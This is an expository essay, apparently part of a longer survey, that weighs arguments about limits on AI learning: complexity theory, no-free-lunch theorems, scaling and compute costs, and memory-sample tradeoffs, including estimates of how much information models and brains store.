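In October 2026, AI systems overturned a different assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (The New York Times, 2026, "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science"). The hypothesis held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) describes an algorithm in which the exponent grows more slowly than n, and reports that an internal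 version of its model Claude found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof came with a computer-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

This does not refute the assumption behind the Ingenia theorem, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be slower than any polynomial-time algorithm. When n is 10,000, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps needs about 10^30 steps, while one that takes n³ steps needs 10^12. P versus NP therefore remains open, as does whether NP ⊄ BPP. NP-hard problems are still NP-hard, because the definition of NP-hardness never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

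The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does weaken the inference that an intractable problem requires an astronomical amount of computation. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is slower than every polynomial, yet at n = 100 it needs only about 2 × 10^13 steps, which one AI chip can perform in a fraction of a second. At n = 1,000 it needs about 10^30. Nobody has such an algorithm for the problems discussed here. But NP-hardness alone doesn't determine the size at which a problem becomes infeasible, and the hypothesis can no longer support the claim that the number of steps must grow exponentially. Even a version of the Ingenia theorem that applied to human behaviour would need a further argument to show that a human life is complex enough to make the computation infeasible.

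### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to count against general learning machines in a similar way. They show that, averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

For example, there are 2^8 = 256 rules that label each of the eight three-bit strings 0 or 1. If a learner has seen the labels of six strings, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two. For either of these strings, two of the four rules give 0 and two give 1. If all 256 rules are equally likely, any prediction of an unseen label has a 50% chance of being right, however sophisticated the learner is.

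This argument needs no assumption about computing power, and it applies to brains as much as to machines. People nevertheless learn, because the world's rules aren't a random sample of the possible ones. Nearly all possible rules for long strings have no pattern, and a world that followed them would look like noise. A learner can do better than chance in our world if it favours the kinds of rules that occur here. Solomonoff's predictor does this by giving shorter programs more weight.

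Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. Convolutional neural networks, which produced the early progress on ImageNet, detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image. This builds in the assumption that an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. The assumption suits photographs but would be useless for images with randomly scrambled pixels.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs a suitable bias, but they don't prevent a machine from having one. Guerzhoy grants that researchers may never find a good bias for human-level intelligence, but notes that nobody has proved that they can't. As the philosopher David Hume recognised, whether induction works at all depends on what the universe happens to be like.

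### The argument from complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a separate argument that does not depend on the speed or memory of computers. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so they reason that no amount of computation will reproduce human intelligence if nobody can model it adequately. They think nobody can, because a person in a natural and social environment is a complex system whose behaviour is non-ergodic.

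In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about half the rounds, and one win and one loss multiply wealth by 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while a typical gambler has about half a percent of the starting amount left. Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are much less regular than this.

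They apply the idea to how machine learning systems are trained. Training reduces a system's average error on past examples, but that error reliably predicts future error only if future cases come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, so in their view the distribution always shifts, and low error in training doesn't guarantee low error later.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the objection that a computer could simulate the brain, which Genewein and colleagues assume. As materialists, they accept that the mind is physical. But they argue that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure, and that even a perfect copy of one brain would not predict an open environment. Another objection relies on theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous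 function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply, correctly, that these theorems don't show that training would find the right network, or that a stable function exists.

But a machine could behave intelligently without being a simulation of a brain. Engineers can build a working learning procedure without knowing the equations of the system it learns about, just as evolution produced brains without a model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and a brain is a finite physical system that has only the past to learn from. So an unpredictable world doesn't stop every finite learner from acting well, and Landgrebe and Smith would need a further reason why it stops machines. The loss of a mathematical guarantee isn't enough, because people don't have one either.

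Guerzhoy makes a related point against the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who doubt that a system trained only on text can learn meaning. Anyone who argues that machines cannot learn to predict physical processes needs evidence about our particular universe, and Guerzhoy considers the history of physics relevant. Physicists have repeatedly found compact laws that hold far beyond the observations they were based on.

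As evidence about present machines, Landgrebe and Smith cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. When a new test whose problems were less likely to be in the training data came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new test was also harder, and that bad tests can't prove human-level AI impossible.

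Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines will not cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026. OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis 17 days later, and the proof could not have been in any training text because nobody had found it yet. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and is not the kind of open environment they mean. Their argument would then apply mainly to work such as running a company or treating patients, where conditions change and a system that had stopped learning would gradually fall behind.

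## Two cases that progress will stall: missing learning methods and rising costs

Several prominent AI researchers agree that today's systems cope badly with unfamiliar situations, but they blame current training methods and think a better method could fix the problem. Others expect progress to slow because each improvement takes more chips, electricity and research effort than the one before. Both arguments could be right even if superhuman learning is possible.

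### What today's training may leave out

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. During the age of scaling, companies could reliably improve models by adding data and compute, so investing in scale carried little risk. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He therefore thinks the field is back in an age of research, this time with much bigger computers.

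Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise far worse than people, meaning that they apply less of what they have learned to new problems. He gives the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when the user points this out. The same model may score very well on difficult programming tests. He compares it to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a classmate who does well after only 100 hours. He suspects that developers add to the problem by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests.

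People may also have a better value function, which is a running estimate of how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model takes thousands of steps before it receives a score, and the training program uses that single score to adjust all of them. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends, and a teenager learning to drive can usually tell when a turn went badly, even if nobody comments. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks models could learn the same things without them, only more slowly. He therefore considers poor generalisation the more basic problem.

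Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors had been doing both for hundreds of millions of years. It is a much worse explanation for how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent to have shaped human evolution. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than machines do, and that their existence proves such a method is possible. He allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to copy. However, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the largest training runs already use hundreds of times as much compute as a human life.

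The obvious objection is that models have kept improving. The news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026, besides the mathematics already described, AI systems translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. This is strong evidence against a general standstill, but Sutskever did not predict one. The examples also come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work, so they are weak evidence of how well models generalise to other jobs.

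Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not reach the human level through scaling alone, and has started a company, AMI Labs, to develop an alternative. It builds on a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a network sees the first half of a video in which a car drives past a tree. A model that generates video would have to predict every pixel of the second half, including the flutter of each leaf, which is both unpredictable and unimportant. A JEPA network instead converts each half into a list of numbers that summarises it, and learns to predict the second summary from the first. The summary can leave out the leaves and keep the car. (The designers must also prevent the network from giving every video the same summary, which would be easy to predict but useless.)

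If such a network also learns how actions change what happens next, it becomes a world model that a machine can use to simulate actions before choosing one. According to Transformer, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun hopes similar models could eventually handle abstract plans, such as breaking the goal of entering a new market into smaller and smaller steps.

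So far, these world models work only for fairly short and specific tasks, and language models may reach human level first. Language models have also formed complex internal representations, because they could not predict text so well without them. Genewein and colleagues treat better world models as one of several likely additions to current systems, and Google DeepMind has been working on them since at least early 2025. So even if LeCun is right about what is missing, progress may not pause for long.

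Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, has a more basic objection. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen there. He describes a learner that acts, observes the result and receives a reward throughout its life. All its knowledge consists of predictions about this experience, so it can keep checking and correcting them. A language model in conversation has no such test of whether it said the right thing, and an unexpected reply does not change its parameters.

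Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Many people cite it to support larger language models. Sutton thinks these models fit the lesson only partly, because they use enormous amounts of computation but get their knowledge from people. He expects systems that gather their own data to overtake them. AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent, since it learned from its own games and beat a program that had started from human games.

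Go, however, has simple rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, believe the world is vastly more complex than any learner or simulator, so a learner's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. They call this the big world hypothesis. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they consider synthetic data a big mistake, and Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

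Patel replies that imitating people is a good starting point for learning from experience. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. A model that solves one problem in a hundred will have about ten successes to learn from in a thousand attempts, whereas a model that produced random tokens would almost never succeed. Patel mentions that models trained this way have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answers that finding a proof is mostly computation, while facts about the physical world have to be learned from the world. He concedes that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily a mistake, but says that researchers who did so have always become locked into it.

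They also disagree about how people learn. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody in the Arctic could figure out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepts this but sees imitation as a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

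Patel seems to be right that language models are not a dead end. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to use more compute than text prediction. So Sutton's description of a system without goals no longer fits how developers train models. It fits better after training, when the parameters normally stay fixed. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that language models would reach human level first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

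### New concepts and missing practice

Learning from human writing might also limit which ideas a model can have. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls this the abstraction barrier. Under this hypothesis, a computer can recombine concepts that people have already put into symbols but can't discover fundamentally new ones, because discovering them requires someone who experiences the physical world and can match symbols to it.

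Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus and the concepts of universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

This is probably true, but no single person could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of further measurements and theories to get from Newton to general relativity. A fairer test would be whether the model could get as far as Newton did, given Galileo's work on falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were both in print decades before the *Principia*. Nobody can run the experiment as described, because far too little writing survives from that period.

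Genewein and colleagues reply that large groups of AI copies might surpass people even if each copy remained at the human level. An AI at the head of such a group could talk to every member without going through layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one model would be different enough to benefit from working together as human specialists do.

This reply is less convincing for fundamental science. People form new concepts, so a system that couldn't would be below the human level in the ability that matters most there. A million copies might do a lot of engineering and mathematics without discovering anything comparable to electromagnetism. Genewein and colleagues also point out that new concepts about the physical world have to be tested in it, so AI might advance only as fast as laboratory science.

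Most jobs don't require new fundamental concepts, but they do require practice. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models become good at whatever they get to practise, and that for most work the necessary data does not exist. The internet is full of descriptions and advice but has few records of people doing the work. Programming is an exception, because the code is itself the work. Reed compares training on descriptions to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games, and notes that Claude writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

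Better sample efficiency would not solve this, since even a very efficient learner learns nothing from zero examples. Developers can create practice tasks by hand, but this is slow. Reed cites Mechanize, a company where an engineer may spend a week making one task that corrects a single weakness in a model.

Simulated practice has problems too. Developers may be unable to tell whether the model is really improving. According to Reed, the people who maintain the software would turn down almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, the programming test discussed earlier. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simulator also can't contain information that doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows for certain whether customers will want a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed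 therefore expects AI to become superhuman at most work only after companies have used it throughout the economy and collected data on the results.

A sufficiently good learner could avoid much of this difficulty. New employees often have no practice at their particular job, yet they become useful within months. Sutskever imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Reed doubts that developers could identify a good method for learning on the job without a diverse set of real problems to test it on, and argues that evolution had such a set. But people can learn programming and tax law, which played no part in the evolution of their brains. Developers could similarly test a learning method by measuring how quickly a system learns unfamiliar games, programming languages or tools.

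Reed's argument is strongest against the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything within months without leaving a data centre. He doesn't deny that superintelligence is possible, and he expects the world to look very different in 50 years.

Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten argue that AI companies have little reason to put most of their effort into finding a new method while the present one keeps producing gains, but could quickly do so if the gains stopped. Under any of these proposals, a stall might then be short, although nobody can predict how long finding a new idea will take.

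### The cost of each further gain

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for training and running large models with less memory. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect rapid progress forget that computation is physical. A computer has to move data as well as calculate with it. Smaller transistors have made calculation very efficient but have improved data movement less. Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance.

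The caches on a chip, which keep data close to the part that calculates, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data has further to travel. Memory already takes up most of the area of a modern chip. Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 operations per second, but that its memory could not supply data fast enough to use that capacity.

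Dettmers also thinks that GPUs, the chips developers use to train most models, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, in his view, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as lower precision. Going from 32-bit numbers to 16, then 8, then 4 bits lets a chip handle roughly twice as many numbers each time, or eight times as many in all. Only two more halvings are possible, because the second would leave one bit per number. He expects improvements in how companies connect chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

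Dettmers claims more generally that linear progress requires exponential resources. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, each halving of the error that more resources can remove takes about a hundred times the compute. He argues that while chips were rapidly getting cheaper, companies could make steady progress with roughly steady increases in spending, but now spending must grow exponentially. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling would last one or perhaps two more years.

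Dettmers doesn't expect new ideas to change this, because most ideas in a mature field refine earlier ones and he considers the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, close to physically optimal. He concludes that superintelligence is a fantasy and that human-level AI will not happen, partly because he counts physical work as part of it, and training data for robots is expensive. Rising costs are a reason to expect slower progress, but they don't show that progress will stop at or below the human level.

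Dan Fu, who works on making AI software run efficiently at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply the same month. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' maximum speed, and models in everyday use often use less than 10%. Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware, because developers trained the models of late 2025 on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had not yet had their full effect.

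Fu's figures leave room for improvement, but the possible gain is limited. Using the chips perfectly would make training five times faster, which equals about one year of growth in frontier training compute at the recent rate. Some of the unused speed is due to chips waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes. Genewein and colleagues similarly warn that time spent moving data can come to dominate as models grow. Fu's reply is therefore a good reason to expect the slowdown later than Dettmers does, but not to rule it out.

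There are other reasons to think Dettmers's dates are too early. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and do not treat that trend as over. Progress in mathematics and programming was also still rapid when the first of Dettmers's two years ended, though a slowdown in 2027 would still be consistent with his forecast.

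### Harder ideas and more researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tried to measure how much harder progress becomes as a field matures. They compared the rate of progress in various fields with the number of researchers. One example was Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. They estimated that maintaining this rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so each researcher contributes about one-eighteenth as much. If AI research follows this pattern, companies will have to keep adding researchers to maintain their current pace.

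Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply. A company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. Part of this growth comes from better chips and higher spending, which may not last. If only software efficiency kept improving, at their estimate of about threefold a year, the same increase would take just over two and a half years.

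That is still very fast compared with the four decades or so over which the chip industry expanded its research. But ideas probably become harder to find as a field advances, however long that takes, so faster research would use up the easier ideas sooner. Artificial researchers would also have to wait for experiments, and in AI many of these are training runs that need the same chips the researchers run on. The reply also holds only if AI systems can do research as well as people, which a missing learning method might prevent.

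Even so, Genewein and colleagues are probably right that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make a noticeable difference. Whether they would speed up progress or only keep it from slowing depends on how quickly new ideas in AI become harder to find, and we can't infer that from the figure for computer chips.

### What each argument predicts

If today's models lack an important way of learning, extra compute should keep improving them at mathematics and programming, where they can practise and a computer can check the results, but leave them much weaker at unfamiliar work. A better learning method could then improve them greatly on chips that companies already own. That method might even come from a fairly small laboratory, since Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs.

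If rising costs are the main obstacle, progress should slow even in mathematics and programming, where models have plenty of practice. The timing should depend largely on the price of compute, and a new learning method would help only until returns diminished again. The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown that has already begun. They fit better with a missing learning method, because so many came from subjects in which models can practise.

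## Does finite memory limit what can be learned?

Mathematicians have proved that it does for some problems. The clearest result concerns a puzzle called parity learning. Imagine a panel of n switches, some of which secretly control a lamp. Someone repeatedly puts all the switches in random positions, and the lamp lights whenever an odd number of the controlling switches are on. The learner has to work out which switches control the lamp. In mathematical terms, the secret is a string x of n bits, and each example is a random string a together with the bit

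b = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means that b is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

### A thousand switches

With 1,000 switches, each example is an equation in 1,000 unknowns. A learner can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, a systematic version of the method schools teach for two or three unknowns. For n switches, *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) gives the requirement as about n + 1 examples and (n + 1)² bits of memory, which is roughly a million bits (125 kilobytes) here. Raz mentions a version that needs only about n²/4 bits, or 250,000.

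A learner with very little memory could instead go through the possible answers one at a time, testing each on fresh examples and moving on when it fails. This takes little more than 1,000 bits, but there are 2^1000 possible answers, or about 10^301. Raz's theorem shows that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory, which is 40,000 bits (5 kilobytes) for 1,000 switches, needs exponentially many examples. It doesn't give an exact number for 1,000 switches, because the proof leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified.

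*Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) summarises why so much memory is necessary. A memory of S bits has 2^S possible states, and in some of them the learner would know a lot about the secret. To reach any particular one of those states, the learner would have to receive a number of examples proportional to n that happen to fit that state, and each fit is exponentially unlikely. The chance of reaching that state is therefore about 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. Even added up over all 2^S states, the chance is close to zero unless S is comparable to n².

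The argument puts no limit on how much the learner can calculate between examples, so a faster computer would not help. It also needs no unproved assumption, unlike the Ingenia theorem, which depends on NP ⊄ BPP. But it does assume that the learner can return to an example only if it stored it. If a training program keeps its examples on a disk and can reread them, the disk counts as part of its memory in the theorem.

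Researchers have since proved similar results for other kinds of rule, including decision trees, low-degree polynomials and parities with noisy answers, and for learners that also have a small quantum memory. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (2026) extends the approach to detecting a pattern hidden in otherwise random data. Lyu and colleagues proved that learners that can go through the same examples several times in the same order still need memory proportional to n² or exponentially many examples to learn parities, for any fixed number of passes. But their general formula divides n² by a constant that contains a factor of 10^18 for two passes and far more for three, so it sets no useful limit for 1,000 switches. They also found that extra passes save some memory, but that saving much takes a great many passes.

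### Which tasks the theorems cover

The problems in these theorems have many candidate rules, and almost any two rules agree on only about half of all inputs, so a nearly correct answer may be useless. A learner that is wrong about only one of the 1,000 switches predicts the lamp no better than chance, because that switch is on half the time.

Most of what people learn, by contrast, is useful even when it is slightly wrong. A child who has mastered most of a language's grammar speaks mostly correct sentences, and a language model whose parameters are slightly wrong still predicts text fairly well. Training depends on this because it improves a network through many small adjustments. Each example also tends to be informative by itself. To estimate how often a bus is late, a passenger only needs to count the trips and the late buses, and can forget the individual days.

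The theorems therefore have little bearing on learning to speak, recognise faces or write software. They apply more naturally to secret codes, and Raz used his result to design an encryption scheme that is secure against any attacker whose memory is below a certain size. They might also apply to some scientific problems, such as explaining a disease that depends on a particular combination of many genes, but nobody has shown how common such problems are.

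The theorems apply to brains as well as computers. Nobody could solve the 1,000-switch puzzle just by watching the lamp, but a patient person could solve it with enough paper to write down a thousand equations, because the paper serves as extra memory.

### Learning a language with almost no memory

Limited memory does less harm in a simplified version of language learning. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem in which an opponent picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list that the learner knows, and reveals its strings one at a time. After some finite time, the learner must produce only new strings that belong to the language. Earlier work showed that this is possible for any list, even an infinite one, if the learner remembers every example.

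Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a learner can still succeed with no memory of past examples, as long as it may answer with a whole set of strings and the opponent doesn't repeat any string forever. The learner succeeds by being cautious. Suppose the two languages on the list are the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3. A learner that sees the number 12 can't tell which language it comes from, so it answers with the multiples of 6, which belong to both. This answer is correct for either language, but it covers only a third of the multiples of 2.

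This loss of coverage can be severe. With 11 languages on the list, a learner without memory can guarantee only that its answers will repeatedly cover at least 1/252 of the correct language. Remembering the most recent examples does not improve the guarantee, no matter how many the learner keeps, because the opponent can put long runs of uninformative strings between the informative ones. If the learner can choose which examples to keep, keeping three raises the guarantee to 1/35, and keeping nine is enough for full coverage.

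Identifying the language exactly is harder. A learner that remembers only its last guess can fail even when the list has just three languages. For any finite list, though, it can always reach an answer that is wrong about only a finite number of strings.

These results describe the worst case, put no limit on how long learning takes, and assume the learner starts with the full list of languages, which no child or language model has. But they show that what a learner remembers can matter more than how much it remembers, which is a reason not to judge a model's memory only by the length of its context window.

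### How much models and people store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured the storage capacity of language models by training them on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. A model that has memorised data can be used to compress it, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. As the amount of training data increased, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

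In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found a lower figure of 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, and counted the knowledge that the models could later use. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more facts than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in small networks that had to memorise random labels. The figure depends on the task and the training method, and nobody has measured it directly in the largest models.

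In *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (2015), Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Where the same nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another cell, the two had the same history of activity and were almost the same size. From the small differences in size, the team estimated that synapses have about 26 distinguishable strengths, which corresponds to 4.7 bits per synapse.

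In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer) used experiments on reading and on memory for pictures to estimate how fast people take in lasting information. After allowing for forgetting, he concluded that a person retains about 10^9 bits over a lifetime. This happens to equal Turing's guess at the storage a machine would need to play the imitation game.

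The table applies these figures to a brain with 10^14 synapses and a model with 10 trillion parameters, the size that Nesov inferred for a leading 2026 model:

| What the estimate counts | Bits | Equivalent storage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable states of the brain's synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 terabytes |
| Random data the model could memorise, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 × 10^13 | 4.5 terabytes |
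| Usable facts the model could hold, at 2 bits per parameter | 2 × 10^13 | 2.5 terabytes |
| Random labels the model could memorise, at 0.8 bits per parameter | 8 × 10^12 | 1 terabyte |
| Information a person retains, by Landauer's estimate | 10^9 | 125 megabytes |

These numbers measure different things. The synaptic estimate counts the states that the connections could be in, whether or not learning can make full use of them, and it depends on human synapses being similar to those in one part of a rat's brain. The nearest equivalent for a model is its file size, which at 16 bits per parameter would be 1.6 × 10^14 bits, about a third of the brain's total. The estimates for models measure how much training can store in a network. No one has a comparable figure for people, since measuring it would mean giving someone random data until they could retain no more. Landauer's figure covers only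 what memory tests can detect, so it leaves out most of what a person knows about how to walk, recognise a voice or drive a car.

The most reasonable comparison is between the facts a model could hold and what Landauer thought people retain, since tests can reveal both. The model's total is about 20,000 times larger, and would still be about 20 times larger if Landauer's estimate were a thousand times too low. People become good lawyers and physicists while remembering far fewer facts than a large model can hold, so a lack of room for facts is unlikely to keep models below the human level at anything.

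### Rules in place of cases

A learner doesn't need to remember every case if it can find a rule that covers them. A table of the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers has 81 million entries and would take about 270 megabytes to store. The instructions for long multiplication fit on a page and work for numbers of any length.

Morris and colleagues saw a change of this kind when they trained models on real text. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Given more data, they memorised less of each passage and began to learn patterns that also applied to new text. Large models have to rely on such patterns because they are trained on far more text than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about one bit for every 500 tokens.

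The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of compression as the basis of learning in general. It describes a memory as a compact representation of data that vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. For example, a photograph of a face may have millions of pixels, but a short description of the person, angle, lighting and expression accounts for most of the differences between such photographs.

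Some facts cannot be compressed, however. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that nobody can deduce when a particular club or university was founded. If it could be any of 500 years, a learner needs about 9 bits to record it, however clever it is. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Among the 93 models whose sizes are public, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by roughly the same amount. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although other researchers had found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of skill on standard tests halves about every three and a half months. Finite storage therefore seems to limit a model's knowledge of arbitrary details much more than its skills, and the model can look up many of those details when it needs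 them.

Raz's theorem shows that compression has a limit, because a learner may have more than enough memory to store a rule but too little to discover it. The answer to the 1,000-switch puzzle takes only 1,000 bits to write down, but a learner needs at least 40 times as much memory to find it from a reasonable number of examples.

### Using a larger store

A learner can also add memory outside itself. Turing based his mathematical model of a computer on a person calculating with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. Its next step depends only on its internal state and the symbol it is reading, so the same table works for a tape of any length. With a suitable table and enough tape and time, a single Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can.

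This leaves open how a learner could acquire such rules from short examples. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) compares two ways of learning to reverse a string of symbols. One learner files each symbol under its position. If it has practised only on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has no experience of what to do at position 41. The other learner moves a counter forward for each symbol it hears and back for each symbol it says, and looks up what it heard when the counter last showed the same value. It never uses the value itself, only whether two values match. It can face only eight different situations, all of which occur in strings of two symbols, so it meets no new situations in longer strings.

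He and Wu built a memory from counters of this kind and trained a small network to operate it. They trained the system on strings of at most five symbols, then added larger counters, and it reversed a string of a million symbols without an error. Another version, trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, solved five tasks at greater lengths, including binary addition, which standard transformers trained in the same way cannot do. They also proved that their machine could run any Turing machine, given an unlimited counter and enough time.

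The counters need few units because they consist of cycles, like the hands of a clock. Cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps need only 28 units in total, but they return to the same combination only after 2,310 steps. He and Wu suggest that the brain's navigation system stores memories in this way. When a string is too long for its counters, the machine begins to confuse one moment with another, and its accuracy falls as their theory predicts. The size of its memory therefore limits the length of string it can handle, but does not change the rule it has learned.

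But He and Wu designed this memory by hand, and the network learned only how to use it. The tasks also had short, exact rules. Being able to carry out any computation doesn't mean being able to learn it, since even a universal computer must be given the right program. Their work does show that a finite learner's skill can extend far beyond the cases it has seen, and that more memory can extend it further without more training.

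### A world larger than any learner

If Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis is right, compression and extra storage will never be enough to overcome the limits of finite memory. According to a summary of Javed's talk published by Amii (2023), an AI research institute in Alberta, there are many problems for which a learner couldn't represent the best way to act even with infinite data. It has to approximate, and the best approximation it can manage changes with its circumstances.

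Under the big world hypothesis, there is always more to learn than any learner can remember. The learner is like a delivery driver who works in ten districts but can remember the streets of only one at a time. The streets never change, but the driver has to forget one district and learn another with every move. A driver with a better memory would do this less often, and one who could remember all ten districts would eventually have nothing left to learn.

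Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) formalize this idea in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They define the goal as maximizing average reward over an unlimited future, with a limit on computation at each step. Without that limit, a good learner in an unchanging world eventually catches up with one that already knows everything relevant. With the limit, it typically never catches up fully. Continuing to adapt can therefore improve performance even if the world never changes, and forgetting does no harm if the forgotten information won't be useful again. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) likewise describe a small agent that must choose what information to keep in a much bigger world.

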